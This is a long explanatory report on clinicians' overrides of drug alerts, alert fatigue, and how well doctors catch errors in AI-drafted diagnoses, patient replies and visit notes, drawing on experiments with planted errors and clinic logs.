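*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 medicines whose alerts physicians often override, so the rate for all alerts is probably higher. For medicines like these, though, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 90% of the time.

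Override rates can also make clinicians look less responsive than they are. A prescriber may close a warning about warfarin and lower the dose an hour later. Researchers would count this as an override if they looked only at button clicks, but as an acceptance if they searched the chart for later changes. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that measured acceptance both ways. Counting later changes raised the acceptance rate from 18% to 47% in one, from 26% to 41% in another and from 40% to 66% in the third. Some of those changes might have happened without the alert, so the higher figures may overstate its effect.

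Inappropriate overrides can still harm patients. In the later Boston study, possible or definite adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. That sixfold difference is the best reason to care about the minority of overrides that are inappropriate. However, it is based on 56 events, and the reviewers could definitely attribute only four of them to the drug. Intensive care patients can become confused or develop an abnormal heart rhythm for many other reasons.

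### Is it fatigue?

"Alert fatigue" is the usual explanation for high override rates, but few researchers have measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes the link between the two that researchers need to test. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

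Ray and colleagues suggest one way to tell fatigue from poor judgment. Clinicians who are simply worn out should override all types of alert at similar rates, whereas those who dismiss one type much more than another may be judging relevance, perhaps badly. In the Boston intensive care units in 2016–2017, clinicians overrode 96.8% of dose alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they were evidently still distinguishing between types of alert.

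*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of alert fatigue. It covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years, using about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. The typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year. At the yield that Pharmaceutical Press reports, those alerts would prevent one potentially serious event about every six years.

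Ancker and colleagues tested two possible explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more information than they can sort, so acceptance should fall as the number of alerts rises. The other is desensitization, in which clinicians gradually get used to a particular alert, so acceptance should be highest when the alert is new and then decline.

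The data fit the overload hypothesis better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But the number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, although Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

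These studies compare different clinicians rather than following the same clinician as alerts increased. A doctor whose patients have more illnesses will receive more reminders and have less time for each. Postponing a cholesterol test because the patient has chest pain isn't alert fatigue. Repeated alerts are also less likely to contain anything new, so a doctor who dismisses the fourth identical message may be using good judgment. Ancker and colleagues used repetition as a proxy for low information because they could not check the relevance of more than a million alerts by hand.

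Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further and varied too little for a good test. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, which suggests that habits or training matter as well as alert volume.

Alert fatigue is dangerous only if clinicians start to miss warnings they should follow, so evidence about wrong overrides would be more telling. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* comes closer to providing it. Of 584 prescribers who triggered kidney-related alerts, the 40 who triggered the most overrode 90.5% of theirs, compared with an average of 70% for the others. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate, and prescribers who overrode less often did slightly better on this measure. Fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could differences in patients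 or overconfidence about kidney dosing among the prescribers who received the most alerts.

Some clinicians never took alerts seriously, so they don't tire of them. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the alerts they had, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Making the same alerts louder would probably not win this doctor's trust.

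Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it would at least distinguish a clinician who has learned to ignore useless alerts from one who has begun to ignore useful ones. The remedy depends on the cause, since cutting the number of alerts should help a tired clinician, but one who underestimates an interaction may need a clearer explanation of the danger.

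### Fewer alerts, better-aimed alerts and hard stops

Tiering sorts alerts by severity, so a dangerous drug combination might open a red box while a minor one produces a passive note. Designers have also added buttons for common corrections, such as halving a dose, and required clinicians to give a reason before overriding an alert. All three approaches are popular, but Hussain and colleagues did not find that any of them raised acceptance across the studies they reviewed. Those studies differed in their patients and in their definitions of a severe interaction, so the result does not settle whether well-designed tiers work in a particular hospital.

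Filtering is meant to remove bad alerts before anyone sees them. In a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, researchers limited interaction alerts to drug combinations that are high-risk in that setting. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, after adjusting for differences between the groups. This is some of the best evidence that fewer alerts can make prescribing safer, though part of the gain may have come from four units that had no interaction alerts before the trial.

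Software can also filter alerts by patient. Clinicians often override allergy alerts because the patient has tolerated the drug before, so the software could record that fact and suppress the next warning. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* takes this approach. Alerts can also be tailored to a patient's laboratory results. Such alerts improved prescribing in nine of the 11 studies that *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* could assess, compared with five of ten for interaction alerts. Most of the underlying studies were weak, however. Across all alert types, 50 of 56 non-randomized studies reported better prescribing, but only eight of 13 randomized trials did.

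In the review by Hussain and colleagues, sending alerts to pharmacists was the only change that seemed to raise acceptance. A pharmacist can check the chart, discard the useless warnings and phone the prescriber about the rest. Doctors may also take advice better from a colleague than from an on-screen alert. But only four of the 22 studies in this comparison used pharmacists, mostly for specific problems such as antibiotic choice and kidney dosing, where the advice may have been better to begin with.

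Pharmacists also tire of bad alerts. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, a study of alerts that pharmacists overrode, recommends removing low-value warnings about food and offering more specific override reasons. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) reports that excessive alerts make pharmacists more likely to miss severe warnings. Routing alerts to a pharmacist may therefore work only while the pharmacist has time to sort them, and a hospital that sends all its warnings to the pharmacy may just shift alert fatigue to the pharmacists.

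A hard stop goes further and blocks the order. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version at two Philadelphia hospitals for the warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole combination described earlier. Penn Medicine, which announced the results in 2010, calls it a "nearly hard stop." Clinicians could override it only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

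The nearly-hard-stop alert made clinicians much less likely to reorder the drug. They did not reorder it within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% under existing practice. The low figure for existing practice is also a reason not to expect too much from pharmacists, although a phone call may take longer than ten minutes to have an effect.

After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial early. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed, two without the antibiotic and two without warfarin. None was harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the new alert was so obviously effective that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

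The nearly hard stop led to about 44 more changed orders and about two delayed treatments per 100 alerts. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of the changes prevented bleeding, which the main result doesn't measure. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, and in those cases the block is an error that the clinician has to get past. Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

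Interaction alerts have improved prescribing but have not clearly improved health. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing, but the fall in harmful interactions was small enough to be due to chance. Deaths were too rare in both groups to show a difference. AHRQ's review of medication decision support as a whole is more positive, with moderate evidence of fewer medication errors and weaker evidence of fewer injuries. However, it covers many kinds of support combined with electronic ordering, which could prevent errors even if nobody read an interaction alert.

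### From drug alerts to signed AI drafts

A hurried clinician dismisses alerts but signs drafts, so the same inattention would produce a high override rate for drug alerts and a low one for AI-drafted notes. An 80% override rate for alerts is therefore not evidence that clinicians are ready to reject a machine's work, and it may even suggest that they would readily accept a draft.

Another difference is that a prescriber has already chosen a drug when the alert appears and can compare that decision with the warning. An AI draft may arrive before the clinician has worked out what the note or reply should say. But the clinician has the whole draft to check, while a prescriber may see only a brief warning and a menu of reasons. The alert studies can't show which of these differences matters more.

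Their evidence about documentation is easier to apply. Prescribers chose "will monitor" but often left no sign of monitoring, and physicians in Taipei accepted hundreds of alerts without changing the drug. There is no obvious reason a box marked "I have reviewed this note" would be more reliable. A hospital could slow the signer down with something like a nearly hard stop, but the Philadelphia trial suggests this would also delay some correct notes and orders. The better the AI, the more of the delayed drafts would be correct.

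Alert records can't show how often clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted notes. When a clinician overrides an alert, the system records the time, the drug and the warning, so a pharmacist can review the chart months later and judge whether the clinician was right. But when a doctor signs a draft that still lists a discontinued blood thinner, the system records an ordinary approval, with nothing to mark the error.

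## Experiments that plant errors in AI output

Researchers can get around this gap in the records by planting the errors themselves. They mix wrong AI outputs with correct ones, give the set to clinicians and count how many of the wrong ones the clinicians miss. Because the researchers already know which outputs are wrong, they can measure the catch rate directly, without asking a panel to judge old charts.

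A clinician who misses a planted error might have made the same mistake unaided, so a miss doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone. Comparing clinicians who get wrong advice with clinicians who get correct advice measures the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Comparing them with clinicians who get no AI advice comes closer to measuring the harm alone. Some researchers instead ask each clinician for an answer first, then show the AI's answer and count how many correct answers clinicians abandon.

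### Wrong diagnoses for physicians trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and diagnostic recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

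Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

The physicians who saw unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the faulty advice scored 73.3%. The preprint reports a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

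These averages understate the gap between the groups on the faulty cases, because they include three cases in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the second group averaged about 62% on the faulty ones, 23 points below the first group. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in the two groups consulted ChatGPT.

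Both groups had access to GPT-4o, so part of the gap arose because the second group missed out on good advice. The trial doesn't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it clearly didn't eliminate it. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests whether a prompt at the moment of decision works better than training alone.

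### Four faulty replies among eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to sign-off, in which physicians approve a draft. Their 20 primary care physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to messages like those patients send through a clinic's website, and could edit a reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

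On average, the physicians missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each one. Between 35% and 45% sent a given faulty draft unchanged, so at least another 20% edited it but left the error in. Editing a draft is therefore not proof that a physician read it carefully.

All but one physician sent at least one error. This result looks worse than the catch rate mostly because there were several errors to miss. Even if physicians caught each error 80% of the time, about 59% would miss at least one of four.

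The ketoacidosis draft shows why this kind of error is hard to see. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body runs short of insulin, and it can be the first sign that a child has diabetes. Like a stomach virus, it often causes vomiting and stomach pain. The child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem. Every sentence of such a reply can be sound advice for a child with a virus, so proofreading won't expose the mistake. The physician has to work out the diagnosis from the original message as if there were no draft, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

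After the exercise, 90% of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy and 75% rated them safe to use. These ratings aren't absurd, since most of the drafts were fine. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis or given outdated vaccine advice when writing a reply from scratch.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured errors of commission (following wrong advice) and of omission (missing a problem because no warning appeared) in one experiment. Unlike the later studies, theirs included a comparison without software checks. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients, whose lists of requested medicines each included one that was dangerous for them. The software made no checks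 for three patients, warned correctly about the dangerous medicine for another three, and for the last three missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one.

| | No checks | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students caught about half of the dangerous prescriptions without software, but only 22% when they had software that failed to flag the danger. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and they could open a respected drug reference from the prescribing screen.

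On these figures, students with imperfect software would still miss fewer dangerous prescriptions than students without it, as long as the software flagged more than about 41% of the dangerous prescriptions. This assumes the students would trust worse software just as much, and it ignores the safe medicines they would withhold because of false warnings.

Practicing radiologists seem to cope much better with false warnings than with missing ones. Taib and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with AI prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly left a cancer unmarked, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also took fewer and shorter looks at those images. But they remained good at clearing healthy patients when the AI marked something harmless,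 according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Radiologists can reject a false mark after examining one spot, but they have to find an unmarked cancer without any hint of where to look.

Some clinicians may act on a false warning without believing it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read brain scans with commercial software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify the disagreement to the doctor who ordered the scan. Better training wouldn't change this, because these radiologists would already doubt the finding.

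The two kinds of error are harder to separate in AI drafts. A physician who sends the stomach-virus reply accepts wrong advice, but also fails to send a sick child to hospital because the draft didn't suggest it. If reviewing drafts is like reading mammograms, clinicians will be better at removing a false statement than at noticing that a necessary one is missing. The blood thinner wrongly listed in a visit note would then be one of the easier errors to catch.

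### Experience helps, but not equally everywhere

Three experiments compared readers with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the one with the most alarming results, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and the wrong ones came only after that.

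In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were wrong by a wide margin. Ten residents were early in their training, and the other ten were advanced and had completed a breast imaging rotation. In the aneurysm study, Kim and colleagues compared how the same readers judged the same false findings with and without the AI's marks.

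The figures below are the share of correct answers. For aneurysms, they are the share of false findings that readers confidently dismissed.

| Task and readers | AI correct, or no AI | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written breast cases, early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
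| Written breast cases, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Aneurysms, residents | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Aneurysms, board-certified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Aneurysms, board-certified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in all three studies, but very experienced mammogram readers still misread more than half of the images the AI had labeled incorrectly, while the advanced residents were hardly affected. The residents probably had an easier task. They read a description of the findings, so they didn't have to spot them in an image, and an estimate that is off by 33 to 80 percentage points is easy to distrust. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 on a five-point scale. The aneurysm result for neuroradiologists comes from only three people.

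The readers whom AI misled most could also gain the most from it. Residents in the aneurysm study found every aneurysm with the software and 69% without it, though they also raised more false alarms with it. Keeping AI away from junior doctors would therefore remove this benefit too. But a rule that accepts any qualified clinician's signature treats sign-off by the readers in the first and last rows of the table as equally protective.

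Advanced residents had more clinical training in the task, while the physicians in Pakistan had training about AI. Nobody has compared the two directly, but knowing breast imaging well seems to protect better against a wrong breast-imaging recommendation than knowing that language models make mistakes. Specialists may also be less inclined to rely on AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, right or wrong. Its own participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. Some of these clinicians may have doubted a recommendation but accepted it anyway.

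### Explanations and citations

The FDA's fourth criterion for unregulated decision support rests on the idea that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can see its basis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest test of this idea. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were images highlighting what the model had relied on.

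Correct predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did show the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. So a product can disclose the basis of its recommendation, as the FDA asks, without making clinicians noticeably better at rejecting a bad one.

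Highlighted images did help in a more recent mammography experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that with them, junior radiologists made biased decisions in 20.0% of manipulated cases, down from 41.7%. Even with the images, senior radiologists made biased decisions in about one in six. Radiologists interpret images for a living, which may be why the highlighting helped them more than it helped the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's study.

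The format of an AI's written explanation also affects how often physicians accept its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared a plain answer, an answer with step-by-step reasoning and a ranked list of possible diagnoses. When the AI's first choice was wrong, physicians followed it in 63% to 80% of cases if it headed a list, but in only 25% to 31% of cases with the other two formats. Physicians may have trusted the list more because it looked more thorough, even though it also gave them alternatives to consider.

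Citations give the reviewer something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The researchers used errors the AI made by itself rather than planting them. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

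Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. Those who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Trusting the sources was a reasonable policy overall, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others, but it failed when the physician was the only safeguard against an AI error.

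The comparison may exaggerate the effect of citations, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the sources after reading the AI's answer, and a physician already persuaded by the answer is more likely to find its sources convincing. The 34.8% figure also comes from just 23 decisions.

### Ten seconds per slide

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. Twenty-eight pathologists and other pathology staff estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system that was very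 accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others.

Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test and the wrong treatment. The AI's advice brought the average estimate closer to the truth, but it moved more estimates to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side. Of 560 estimates, wrong advice moved 38 (about 7%) from the right side to the wrong side, and correct advice moved 29 the other way.

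These reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But the wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The countdown also doesn't closely resemble a pathologist's workday, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

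The 7% figure is not directly comparable with the two thirds of faulty drafts that Biro's physicians missed, because the denominators differ. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was wrong to begin with. In the dermatology experiment, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong AI advice in 17 of the 48 cases where that could happen, or 35%. As a share of all 736 decisions, those 17 cases would be 2.3%.

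In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the pathology data to measure how much the AI's number influenced participants. It affected the final estimate almost as much as the participant's own earlier judgment did. The countdown increased the AI's influence, but the participant's own judgment still counted for slightly more. Participants who were more experienced, or who had been confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. Those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. A clinician's confidence when signing may therefore come from the AI.

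Working from AI drafts also saves time. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three planted errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant change in clinically significant errors. That is encouraging, but a pilot with only three readers could have missed a sizable increase in errors.

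### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these samples are small, except for Jabbour's 457 clinicians and Lyell's 120 students, who were not yet doctors. The finding that wrong AI advice lowers accuracy is still fairly secure, because it recurs across many tasks. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for example, reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct AI advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice. The size of the effect in any particular clinic is much less certain.

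Planted errors are also far too common to be realistic. They appeared in 22% of the message drafts, 30% of the later mammogram ratings and half of the breast-risk estimates. People miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so these catch rates are probably higher than they would be in a clinic. On the other hand, participants may take less care in a simulation, where nobody can get hurt, than they would with their own patients.

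The instructions matter as well. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that when Gertz and colleagues asked radiologists to find the errors in 200 reports seeded with them, senior radiologists caught 89.3% and other radiologists 80.0%. Those errors included misspellings and confusions of left and right, which are easier to spot than a missed diagnosis. Even so, the catch rate for message drafts was only 33%, which suggests that people find many more errors when they are looking for them than when they are trying to get through their messages.

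Without an unaided comparison group, it is easy to blame the AI for mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of the consultations where they could see it. When the AI ran in the background and physicians could not see its suggestion, their diagnosis still matched its wrong one in 40.4% of consultations. The difference was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent deference in such a study may come from cases that are hard for both physicians and AI.

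In invented cases, the clinician and the software also see the same few paragraphs or the same image, so the clinician loses their main advantage, which is knowing things about the patient that the software doesn't. The results therefore apply best to a doctor working through a queue of drafts about patients someone else has seen. But oversight can also fail with real patients. In the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, more than half of the harmful recommendations that *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* identified reached the final record.

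Hardly any of these researchers asked what would have happened if nobody had reviewed the AI's output, which is the comparison that matters most for a sign-off rule. The dermatology experiment provides enough figures to work it out. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

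If the physicians are treated as reviewers of the AI's answers, they caught 34% of its errors, almost the same share as with the faulty message drafts, and gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases the AI got right. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and this AI was wrong 12.5% of the time. The physicians' final answers were wrong 17.4% of the time, so accepting every AI answer would have produced 36 more correct ones. However, the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them less likely to give up a wrong answer than a doctor who starts from a draft.

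## AI notes, messages and prescription renewals signed in practice

Logs from working clinics are less alarming than the experiments. Clinicians edit most AI-drafted notes before signing them and ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. In a Utah pilot, physicians questioned roughly one in eleven of the prescription renewals an AI recommended. As a group, these clinicians were clearly not signing everything unread. But the logs rarely record which outputs were wrong, so they can't show how many errors the clinicians caught.

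### Visit notes at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports their ratings of a sample of the drafts. Each physician was supposed to rate 20, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356. They looked for four kinds of error and scored each one from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

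| Kind of error | Drafts with it | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out information the physician would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Made up something nobody had discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Misreported or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two thirds of the drafts had no errors. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that scored 4 or 5. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, in two months the scribe produced about 400 drafts with an error this serious, or 13 per physician.

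The real number may be higher, because an error counted only if the physician noticed it. These physicians were well placed to notice errors, since they had conducted the visits themselves, typically about four hours earlier, and the survey specified what to look for. But a physician who had forgotten a patient's remark would not have noticed that the draft omitted it.

The scribe's vendor separately measured how much of each note physicians changed, but technical problems limited the note-by-note figures to 960 notes. The median physician edit changed 9% of the words, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had written them. Individual physicians' average edits ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words.

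The physicians may have read those 143 notes before signing them. If two thirds of drafts had no errors, about 650 of the 960 needed no correction, so the physicians changed many notes that were already accurate. At the rate found in the rated sample, about 51 of the 960 drafts would have contained a serious error. The published percentages would be the same whether the physicians corrected all 51 or all 51 were among the notes they left unchanged, so the catch rate for serious errors could be anything from zero to 100%. Analyzing the ratings and the edits together might have narrowed that range, but Taylor and colleagues did not do this.

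The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how many errors physicians fixed. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. They may have added examination findings they had not spoken aloud, or rewritten the text in their usual style. Correcting a tenfold overdose in a 500-word note changes only 0.2% of the words. Physicians can edit a draft and still leave an error in it, as some did in the experiment with planted errors in message drafts.

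Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals track how many notes go unedited, to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. A rise would be worth investigating, but it could also mean that the vendor had improved the scribe. They also suggest that several reviewers compare AI drafts with visit transcripts. If the reviewers also checked the signed notes against those transcripts, a hospital could calculate both the catch rate and the wrong-correction rate. That would take far longer than the survey, which took a median of 38 seconds to complete, but a few hundred notes would be enough for a rough estimate.

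### After the note is signed

Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should follow errors beyond the draft, because other people and software reuse signed notes. A later note may copy the text, a referral may summarize it, and billing staff may code from it. If the scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. If the scribe records the wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat the error. Clinicians already spread errors by copying and pasting old notes, but an AI scribe introduces errors that nobody typed.

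Sorin and Klang point out that omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing in the note marks the gap. They were also the most common error at UC Davis. Physicians there reported them when asked directly, whereas a doctor with fifteen notes to sign at the end of the day has to remember each visit unprompted.

An error is also harder to catch after a clinician has signed the note containing it. If a doctor signs a note that wrongly lists a blood thinner and another AI tool later summarizes the record, a clinician who checks the summary against the record will find the drug in a note that a colleague approved.

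Sorin and Klang's article is a commentary, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. The study of Kenyan clinics did track whether harmful AI advice reached the final notes, but that AI advised clinicians rather than transcribing their conversations. Doctors may catch more of an AI scribe's errors because they have just heard the conversation it summarizes, or fewer because they probably expect transcription to be routine and check it less carefully than advice.

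Notes written without AI also have omissions. But Sorin and Klang cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes with human note-takers across five standardized primary care visits, in which the human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organization and usefulness. People taking notes for a study may be more thorough than a doctor who is running late, so the AI's disadvantage could be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

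### Replies to patients' messages

Clinicians reject AI drafts much more often when answering patients' messages. The software shows a draft beside the patient's message, and the clinician can start from it or write a new reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health care staff at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and usage rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions.

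Other health systems report similar figures. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers one pilot in which staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts and another in which they used an average of 20%. In a third pilot, staff used 17.5% of drafts overall but 35.8% in a follow-up period that added nurses. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

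This looks very different from the planted-error experiment, in which physicians often sent faulty drafts unchanged. One likely reason is that physicians in the experiment had to deal with every draft, whereas clinicians at work can ignore one. They don't have to dismiss it, as they would a drug alert, or justify their decision. The experiment may therefore overstate how many bad drafts reach patients, but it still shows what can happen once a physician decides to work from one.

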